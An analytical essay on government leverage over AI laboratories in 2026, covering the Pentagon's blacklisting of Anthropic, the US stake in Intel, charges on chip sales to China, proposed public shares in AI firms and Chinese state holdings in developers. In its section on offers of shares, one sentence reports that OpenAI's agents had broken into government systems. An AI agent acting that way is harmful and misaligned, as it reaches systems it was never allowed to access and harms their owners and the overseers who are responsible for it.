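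Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, and that she did not believe Congress had meant that. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would also count as a supply-chain risk.

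If the ruling stands, Washington will have strong leverage over every laboratory that sells to the military, because almost all of them train their models to refuse some requests. That would fit Cheng and Katzke's prediction well, but the case was not yet settled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

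The designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Once officials had written the ban into a Pentagon contract, the contractor could not use Claude to perform that contract but could still use it for unrelated work. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the interview. That list is much broader than the two limits in the court record, so either Michael was exaggerating or the two sides disagreed more than they had in March.

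### The other suppliers

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements of the same size as Anthropic's, so it was already paying four competing laboratories when the dispute began. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic.

| Laboratory | Examples of what US agencies obtained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 on a closed network for intelligence agencies, through Microsoft, in 2024; a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025; models for classified military networks in 2026 |
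| Google | A Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million; the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025; classified work in 2026 |
| xAI | A Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Meta | Permission from late 2024 for defense agencies to use its open-weight Llama models |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov from March 2025; a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million; Mythos for selected agencies in 2026 |

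The four Pentagon agreements were worth at most $800 million, less than the cost of a destroyer, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their products to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The companies wanted the government as a customer, partly for prestige and partly in the hope of larger contracts later. A government that could rent the best models in the world at those prices had no financial reason to buy the companies that made them.

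The Energy Department got similar cooperation. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists could use it for work that included nuclear security. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects when someone asks Claude for help building one. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to support its Genesis Mission.

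The break with Anthropic disrupted some of this. The nuclear agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The Treasury, the State Department and others removed Claude from their systems. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The speed of these changes is some evidence that agencies could do without Claude, at least for office work.

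Replacing Claude in military operations took longer. The Pentagon had given itself about six months and meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic's lawyers found it absurd that the government insisted the company keep supplying the military for half a year while calling the company too dangerous for other contractors to use. But a long transition is to be expected when a replacement exists but still has to be installed and tested. If Claude had had no competitors, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and trying to force the company, and the DPA threat would have been much more serious.

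### Mythos, which had no ready substitute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and rival suppliers could not immediately offer an equivalent. If officials resort to stronger measures when they have no alternative, we would expect them to have done so then.

Officials asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model instead, and the company agreed. It briefed senior officials before it let any outside organization use the model, and on April 17 Amodei met officials at the White House. Around the same time, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, and the White House budget office worked on rules that would let other agencies do so. During these weeks, the government was also defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in two courts. Lin took this as a sign that officials never really feared sabotage. Michael told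 CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". That fairly describes how the administration behaved, but it does little to explain why officials would trust a company that might sabotage one model to supply a more powerful one.

Anthropic's willingness to help better explains why the government left it alone over Mythos, since competition cannot. The company had refused two uses of Claude, but it supported most of what the military and the intelligence agencies did, and it wanted them to use Mythos to defend American networks. Nobody knows what Washington would have done if a laboratory had built a similar model and denied the government access.

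### The June restriction on foreign access

Two months later the administration restricted what Anthropic could do with its own products. A June order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 led the company to suspend access to both models.

The legal basis was unclear. The order resembled export control, which the Commerce Department mainly handles. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The Biden administration had issued the rule that came closest to covering the case in January 2025. It required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

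The restriction was temporary, and by November Anthropic had a newer version, Fable 5.2, on the market. While it lasted, it gave the government the power to deny a model to foreigners, which Cheng and Katzke had expected it to want, without a change of ownership. Anthropic complied even though it was suing the government at the time. A company that fought such an order might have won, because the legal authority for it was unclear, but it would have had to keep its best products off the market or risk penalties while it waited for a ruling.

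The order was also crude, cutting off allies as well as adversaries and some of the researchers who had built the models. Officials could have written a narrower order without owning the company, for example one that let its foreign staff keep access and blocked only customers in certain countries.

### Voluntary access and the White House Accord

The administration was much gentler with the industry as a whole. Its June executive order left early access to new models up to the laboratories and gave the government no general power to delay a launch.

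In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI safety institute test their major models before and after release, and the Trump administration kept the institute under a new name. The June order mostly extended this existing practice to more companies. It allowed for 30 days before release, which was long enough to check whether a model could hack into power plants. If officials found that it could, they would still have had to persuade the company to hold it back or find some other law to stop it.

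The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, went further. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord was not limited to future systems. Its commitments are voluntary. In a follow-up on December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

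Neither deadline had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would comply. They had good reasons to, since most of them wanted government contracts and all of them had seen what happened to Anthropic. But the commitments were only promises, so a company that missed a deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the president without breaking a law. The companies would also hire the auditors themselves.

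This is less control than Cheng and Katzke's argument might suggest. They expected Washington to keep adding stronger measures as its worries grew. After the July attacks, a government anxious about security could have required licenses, posted its own inspectors in the laboratories or limited training runs. The administration instead made a more modest request, for safety teams and auditors, and got roughly what it asked for.

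### What ownership would have added

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to provide Claude for all lawful purposes, but nine months after the ultimatum it still had to do without Claude for what Michael called "war activities". Anthropic had kept both of its limits even though Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences and Hegseth had tried to cut the company off from the whole defense industry.

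The small sum at stake helps explain why the pressure failed. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of the company's revenue, which was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cheng and Katzke's model works best for a company like Lockheed Martin, which earns most of its money from the US government. Frontier laboratories sell mainly to businesses and the public.

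Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have given the government far more leverage. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But the ban was the measure the government's lawyers could not defend. After Lin blocked it in March, Anthropic kept growing quickly.

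If the government had owned the laboratory, it could have avoided these difficulties by quickly deleting the two limits from the contract and training the next version of Claude however it liked. Control without ownership therefore gave the state less than a takeover would have. The state must have gone without a takeover because what it lacked wasn't worth one, since other laboratories could supply nearly the same thing.

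Hegseth's words on February 24 are the best evidence that governments could get what they wanted without owning the laboratories. With threats of both exclusion and compulsion available, he mentioned the other suppliers and chose exclusion. Few episodes in the record come as close to showing an official weighing the alternatives, but this one covers only the military's use of chatbots during a few weeks in early 2026. The argument is much weaker for the early 2020s. The government hardly used the laboratories' models until 2024, so it left the companies alone because it wanted little from them and did not need a substitute for owning them.

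Competition protects the laboratories only while there are several suppliers. If one had pulled far ahead of the rest, or if they had all refused the same request, the Pentagon could not have solved its problem by switching suppliers. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had asked their companies to refuse together, but neither company agreed.

Even so, OpenAI, the replacement, added a ban on domestic surveillance to its agreement with the Pentagon. The ban was close to one of the two limits that Hegseth had refused to accept from Anthropic.

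## Why did the United States take a share of Intel and of chip sales but not of an AI laboratory?

In August 2025, half a year before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel and announced it would take a cut of two other companies' chip sales to China. In 2026 President Trump talked several times about getting shares in AI companies too, and OpenAI reportedly offered him some. By early December the government had stakes in dozens of companies, but none in a frontier laboratory.

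The chip companies all needed something the government already controlled. Intel was waiting for grants, and Nvidia and AMD needed export licenses to sell their AI chips to China. Officials had much less leverage over the laboratories. This explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because in June 2026 officials briefly controlled something that Anthropic badly wanted.

### How Intel's grants became shares

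Intel was struggling by 2025. It had lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024 and had largely missed the AI boom, partly because it declined to invest in OpenAI in 2017, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. It was building factories that would also make chips for other companies, a business called a foundry. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, was to pay for part of the construction. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to give Intel up to $7.9 billion as it completed each stage of its projects in four states. A separate program, Secure Enclave, promised about $3 billion more for making military chips.

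Intel had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS Act grant by the end of June 2025. Its finance chief had called the grant contract "ironclad", but Trump had told Congress in March that the act was a "horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the rest of the money.

The government arranged its stake in Intel in 15 days. On August 7 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's new chief executive, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11, and Trump later said he had suggested that the United States should get 10 percent of the company. A week after the meeting, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, called Intel's finance chief with an offer. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's notes of the call, which WIRED had obtained from court documents. Shapiro warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking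 that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the directors could say no, but told them to weigh the value of having the administration on their side. The minutes of a board meeting record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers deny that the board simply gave in. They argue that it negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the factory grants.

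The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the securities regulator, and in Intel's press release.

| Term | What Intel and the Commerce Department agreed |
|---|---|
| Money | $5.695 billion in factory grants, paid at closing, and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, paid as Intel did the work |
| Shares | 433.3 million, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each |
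| Timing | 274.6 million shares at closing; the other 158.7 million stayed in escrow until Intel received the Secure Enclave money |
| Warrants | The right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's share of its foundry business fell below 51 percent |
| Votes | The government votes as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as breaches of the deal |
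| Other rights | No board seat and no special access to information |
| Resale | None for a year, and after that only through broad public offerings |

The government got its Intel shares by releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. Other investors bore the cost, because the new shares made each existing share a smaller part of the company.

When the government became Intel's largest shareholder, it also gave up much of its control over the factories. According to Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025), filed after the closing, the two sides dropped the construction milestones, the government's right to part of the cash from unusually profitable projects, and most of the rules on how Intel treated its workforce. Intel still could not spend the grants on dividends or sell itself to certain foreign buyers. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate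 Banking Committee (2025), complained that Trump had handed over billions "with no meaningful strings attached". That is slightly unfair, since the warrants would make it expensive for Intel to sell its foundry. Using them would raise the government's stake to just under 15 percent.

### The stake's value and the case against it

Intel's shares were trading a little below $25 when the two sides signed, so the government's holding was worth almost $11 billion. Trump boasted that the country had paid nothing for it. By May 2026 the holding was worth more than $50 billion, and he told Fortune that he "should have asked for more", as Malay Mail (2026) reported. The holding reached $61.7 billion on June 30. A hostile column, Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), valued it at $27.1 billion on December 1.

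These figures slightly overstate the government's position because they include the shares in escrow. Intel released only about 24 million of those in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. When the program ended, the government would receive half of any shares left in escrow without paying more, and Intel would cancel the rest.

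Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026, argues that the contract is void because no law allows the government to acquire stock in a publicly held company. He also objects to the voting agreement, which he says gave the directors control of nearly a tenth of the votes at the other shareholders' expense. His claim about the law is too broad, because in 2018 Congress explicitly allowed another agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy minority stakes. But Congress had not explicitly given the Commerce Department that power, so the department relies on its general authority to make grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate.

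A Lawfare analysis argues that the Intel deal probably complied with the text of the CHIPS Act but went against its purpose, since Congress meant the money to get factories built. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed making grant recipients give the government shares or warrants, but the Senate did not adopt the idea. A court could infer that Congress did not want the government to own shares, or only that it did not want to require this. Intel's first filing on the deal warned investors that a court or Congress might later find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". A federal judge was due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

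Even if the government wins, the same reasoning may not justify a takeover. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. Lawfare describes this as a possible limit on majority stakes. The government would therefore probably have needed a specific law to take 51 percent of OpenAI, even though an official could defend taking 10 percent of Intel with a broad reading of a grant program.

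### A cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia's chip was the H20, a less powerful chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules, which the administration had restricted in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a model for other companies. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned that paying might expose it to lawsuits.

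The legal problem is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the charge rose with the value of the cargo. Export-control law also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. Officials could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but a company that would lose a large market by refusing has little choice.

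In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and raised the government's cut to 25 percent, according to JD Supra. This time officials put the policy into legal form. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, the Commerce Department no longer presumes it will refuse applications to sell such chips to China and instead considers each on its merits.

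The 25 percent came from a separate order. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes a proclamation of January 14 that put a duty on a narrow group of advanced chips imported into the United States but not intended for use there. The proclamation relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

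Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China could pass through the United States, where the importer would pay the duty before re-exporting it. Companies can often reclaim duties on re-exported goods, but National Law Review points out that the proclamation rules this out.

The government had therefore turned a share of export revenue into an import tax, which the Constitution allows. A judge might still ask whether a duty that falls mainly on goods bound for China is really an export tax. Two shareholders sued Nvidia for its records in January 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors over the 15 and 25 percent charges. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement (Attack of the Fanboy, *Why did Intel give the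 US government a 10% stake?*).

The government appears to have collected little from the chip sales, at least at first. Nvidia said in late August 2025 that nothing concrete had yet come of the arrangement, although a few customers in China had licenses. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's second-quarter results included no H20 revenue from China. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". The same letter cites a short seller, an investor betting against Nvidia, who alleges that a fifth of its computing revenue still came from China through smuggling and middlemen. If that is right, the government received no share of those sales either. In September 2026, Trump nevertheless cited the government's share of chip sales as an example of what he had earned for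 the country.

### Forty-one companies

The Intel deal was the largest of a series. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who calls the practice "state corporatism," counted 12 companies in which the government had taken permanent, direct stakes by February 2026 (Lincicome 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*). A later Cato count reached 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The two totals are not quite comparable, because the later one includes the golden share in US Steel, which carries no financial interest. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington research center CSIS, put the total committed at about $10 billion, nearly all of it in Intel.

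Several of the other deals followed the same pattern as Intel's.

| Company | What the government could give | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | Approval of a Japanese company's purchase | A golden share |
| MP Materials, a producer of rare earths and magnets | $400 million, a guaranteed minimum price and orders for magnets | Preferred stock and a ten-year warrant, about 15 percent in all |
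| Lithium Americas, a mining company | More time to repay a federal loan | Warrants for 5 percent |
| Trilogy Metals, a mineral explorer | $35.6 million | 10 percent |

The government could offer each company something valuable that was hard to get elsewhere, and none of them gave up shares simply because the president wanted the government to own some.

The US government had bought stakes in companies before. By the mid-1930s a federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, owned stakes in about half the country's banks. According to Lawfare, such holdings since the 1950s have usually been temporary and part of a rescue. Tad DeHaven, who compiled the Cato count, says lawmakers had usually approved them, whereas the Trump administration built its portfolio without a new law. The portfolio is also hard for outsiders to track, because the government's stakes in privately held companies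 such as Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, leave no public securities filings (Fortune, 2026).

### Offers and demands for shares in AI laboratories

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first prominent person in the industry to suggest giving the public a share. According to the Miami Herald, he raised the idea privately with administration officials during 2025, proposing that several AI companies donate stock to start a fund. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". In early June Altman took the proposal to Congress, where he met Senator Sanders and leaders of both parties.

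Altman had a commercial reason to be generous. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* reported that some industry leaders thought AI would be less unpopular if every American gained from it, and that supporters in the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time stock tax that would have put half of the largest AI companies' shares into a fund that distributed the gains to the public. This was the only proposal of 2026 that came close to nationalization. Half of the shares is not quite a majority, but in most listed companies it would be enough to choose the board. It might not have been enough at Anthropic, where the founders' voting majority comes from a special share, unless the law also overrode the company's voting rules.

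On June 5, a few days after Sanders announced his plan, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that a partnership between the AI companies and the public would be "a beautiful thing" and that he expected to meet the companies soon. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* contrasted Trump's voluntary stakes with Sanders's compulsory tax. It also calculated that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow.

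Fortune (2026) was more critical, calling a stake in companies that were losing billions a "bailout in a blazer". That description would have fit a purchase of shares, but it seems wrong for a gift, because the government would put in no money and could lose only the value of the shares it received.

OpenAI went furthest toward giving the government a stake, reportedly offering 5 percent of the company in July. That share would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's spring valuation and $62.5 billion by November. Both sums exceed what the Intel stake was worth in December. Anthropic took no part, and both it and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company.

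Trump ruled out nationalization in an interview with TIME on September 28, published three days later. The interviewers then asked why the government did not take shares in the laboratories, as it had with Intel. He answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan reports that Trump then claimed the Intel stake had earned the country about $60 billion, roughly the value of the entire holding at its June peak.

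The interviewers brought up shares and Trump agreed that they were possible, which does not sound like a plan. He had eaten dinner with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the evening before, and described him warmly. After reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems, he also warned that AI companies could face unacceptable penalties for such break-ins, but he did not suggest that shares could settle the matter.

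### What the government held over the laboratories

Officials had no unpaid grants to withhold from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Pentagon's agreements were worth at most $100 million a year to each company, so neither would have given up billions of dollars in stock to keep one. The laboratories also didn't need federal money to buy chips, because investors were still lending to them and buying their shares.

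OpenAI had nearly given the government this kind of leverage in the autumn of 2025, when its finance chief suggested a federal backstop for its borrowing. In 1980, the government guaranteed loans to Chrysler in return for warrants to buy the carmaker's stock, and it sold the warrants at a profit in 1983. The White House ruled out a bailout for AI companies, so the government never had a guarantee to exchange for shares.

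The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's best models closely resembled the licensing of chip exports. Anthropic needed the order lifted much as Nvidia needed a license, and the order came in the same month that Trump was praising the idea of public stakes. If leverage alone produced deals, officials would have asked for shares, or at least for a percentage of Anthropic's foreign sales. No report suggests that they did, and the denials the following month are evidence that they did not.

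One plausible reason is that officials presented the order as an urgent security measure, and asking for stock would have made the security justification look like an excuse. Another is that Anthropic, unlike Intel, was not short of cash, having just raised $65 billion. A third is that Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's measures, and a demand for shares would have given its lawyers another argument that the government was abusing its power.

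OpenAI was friendlier, but no official had the job of turning its offer into a deal. In the Intel deal, a lawyer at one department named a price and a deadline, and the money was already in the budget. For AI, Congress had not created the fund that Altman and Sanders both wanted, and the government could not buy shares at market prices unless Congress provided the money. A free transfer from OpenAI alone would have cost Microsoft and its other investors tens of billions of dollars while Anthropic and Google gave nothing. That may be why Altman wanted the companies to donate together. OpenAI's directors would also have had to explain what the company got in return, as Paisner asked Intel's directors to do. They could have cited goodwill, but that is hard to value in court.

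The administration was also divided, since David Sacks and Emil Michael had both spoken against government stakes in the big AI companies. Trump could have overruled them, as he had dismissed bigger objections to the Intel deal. More likely, he did not want the shares enough to press for them.

### The talk of a stake in Nvidia

Nvidia is a test of this explanation because it is as rich as any company in the world but still depends on the government for export licenses. On November 23 Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal trouble, including claims of insider trading. By December 1 the news site Semafor had reported that he had raised the idea with White House officials but not yet with the company, and that several of the officials thought he was serious. Townhall reports that Bessent opposed it, arguing that Nvidia did not need government aid.

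Bessent's objection assumes that the government takes a stake in return for helping a company, which fits Intel well. Trump seems to see stakes more as good investments that he failed to make. If he does obtain one in Nvidia, it will suggest that the government can push a healthy company into a deal when it controls the company's access to a market. The laboratories would then have more reason to worry, since they also sell abroad.

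Trump's finances complicate any such deal. CBS News reports that his disclosures list Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though a White House spokesman says outside institutions manage his investments. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes in 2027.

### Nationalization or a business deal?

The moves occupy quite different places on the ladder of control that runs from reporting rules to full operation by the state.

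| Move | Place on the ladder | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on chip sales to China | Below any form of ownership; a tax joined to a license | In force |
| Stake in Intel | Minority stake | In force, with a lawsuit pending |
| OpenAI's reported 5 percent | Minority stake | No deal |
| Sanders's 50 percent tax | Just short of majority ownership | Not passed |
| Stake in Nvidia | Minority stake | Under discussion |

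Critics on the free-market right tend to see the deals as one movement toward state control. The Washington Examiner's *The dangers of Trump's venture socialism* quotes DeHaven calling them "ad hoc partial nationalization". A Cato Institute writer discussed the golden share, the Intel stake and the Nvidia arrangement together, but admitted that it wasn't clear what to call the practice. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned other technology executives in June that the people who wanted to nationalize the laboratories had momentum, and that too many of his peers assumed it could never happen in America.

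The people who made the deals describe them as investments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that on the day of the Intel agreement, Trump said he did many deals like it and promised more. In 2026 he joked that he should have been a stockbroker. Intel told the court that the stake aligns the government's interests with Intel's. Sanders also welcomed the Intel stake as a fair return for public money.

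A former Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that taking shares can help secure supplies of chips and minerals. But the official thinks the administration has stretched laws written for grants and loans, and that Congress should decide when the government may become an owner.

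The terms of the Intel deal favor the business reading. The government agreed to vote with the board and gave up its construction milestones, which it would not have done if it planned to run Intel. The critics have a stronger case about what happened later. Tan sought Washington's approval before Intel sold new shares in 2026, although the contract did not require it, according to Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO sought US blessing for Intel's secondary offering*, which summarizes a Semafor report. Lutnick approved the sale, and the government chose not to buy any of the new shares.

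A company can consult the government without selling it shares. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after forcing him out. The board said input from senior American officials had persuaded it that his return posed no risk to national security. At Intel, the government was the largest shareholder, but its contract required it to vote for the directors the board nominated.

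## Why did governments outside the United States not take over laboratories?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where the Constitution protects owners, investors paid for nearly everything, and few officials wanted state ownership. Other governments had different laws and beliefs, so comparing them with the United States helps test these explanations. The comparison is limited because few of them had a frontier laboratory to take over.

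| Situation | Country | Main developers | The state's position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several laboratories near the frontier | China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai) | Registration, rationed chips and mostly small shareholdings |
| The head office of a frontier laboratory with a foreign owner | Britain | Google DeepMind | No shares |
| Private developers behind the frontier | France, India | Mistral, Sarvam | A small public holding in Mistral; reports of a possible stake in Sarvam |
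| Developers that belonged to the state, or to companies it controlled, from the start | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Russia | Technology Innovation Institute, Humain, Sberbank | Full or majority ownership |

China is the most useful case, because it had laboratories worth taking and a government with far more power over companies than Washington's.

### Registration and rationed chips

Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies in China to register a chatbot or similar service before offering it to the public if it could influence public opinion. The rules require a security assessment and respect for what the government calls core socialist values, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice from the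 Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Another 955 products that ran on an already registered model had gone through a simpler local procedure. Both figures count products rather than models or companies.

Registration gives Chinese officials clear authority to block a product before its release, which American officials lacked when they restricted Fable 5. The rules don't cover research, so a company may train a model for its own use without registering it.

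Chinese officials also decide who gets the best foreign chips. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent* reported that officials had approved purchases of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips by the three companies. One source said the conditions were so strict that customers were not yet placing orders. By July 2026 the plan had shrunk to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies asked for. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the companies could use the chips only for training and only on public data, and had to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

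A Chinese laboratory that wanted these chips therefore needed a license from Washington and permission from Beijing. Because it depended on officials for the chips to build its next model, it had good reason to listen to them, regardless of who owned its shares.

China's system is less orderly than this can make it sound. Cheng and Lim (2025) point out in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that writers often portray the country's approach to AI as comprehensive and top-down. War on the Rocks describes a government struggling to impose coherence on 5,100 AI companies. ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 percent in May 2024, its rivals followed within days, and the price war was still going on two years later. Regulators also have to find out what companies are doing. In September 2026 they were reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed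 their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of foreign reporting.

### Small shares and state funds

The Chinese state owns shares in technology companies, but usually very few. In April 2021 a state investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, and a government official named Wu Shugang joined its board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. An Alibaba unit made a similar deal, and Tencent was negotiating one in early 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023). In 2016 China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content.

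These are golden shares in the sense used here. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, said they had let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content more directly. But the government designed them in response to social media and news apps, not to control the training of AI models, and it bought the ByteDance share a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. It is not publicly known whether the government has used the shares to control training.

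State money reached the independent laboratories later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for the company out of his own hedge fund and refused outside investors for years. Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang was the largest investor in its first funding round, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Fortune (2026) had incorrectly reported in May 2026 that the state fund that finances China's chipmakers was leading the round.

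The state invested only about 1 billion yuan, through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, according to TrendForce (2026). But the fund got better terms than the other outside investors, who had to join a partnership that Liang manages, gave up their votes and could not sell for five years. The fund invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its votes, The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported.

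DeepSeek's second funding round, in November, raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. More than a fifth of the money came from state investors, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom were among the new backers. The new investors hold about 17 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's share is roughly 3.5 percent, mostly without voting rights.

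The table gives the state's shares in the other independent developers for which figures or named investors are available. The data come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a commercial data firm's study of company filings.

| Company | State's share, August 2026 | Who controlled the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before the second round | 0.28% | Liang, with 81.6% |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies | The founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
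| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight allied shareholders, with 30.2% |
| StepFun | Not known; Shanghai state investors joined its January 2026 round | Not clear after a change of legal form in April |

The 18 public bodies that account for 18.1 percent of Moonshot all hold their stakes indirectly. WireScreen found them by tracing each investment fund back to the people and institutions whose money it manages. The largest holder is the national pension fund, with 7.4 percent. An American teachers' pension fund can similarly invest in a startup through a venture capital firm without running the startup. The figures cover only the companies' Chinese operating businesses, not the holding companies abroad through which foreign investors usually take part.

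Local governments often had their own motives. State-backed investors from Hangzhou put money into Zhipu in 2025, and HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story, describes the investment as part of the city's effort to become a center for AI. Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province. This was ordinary regional development policy and had little to do with controlling a dangerous technology.

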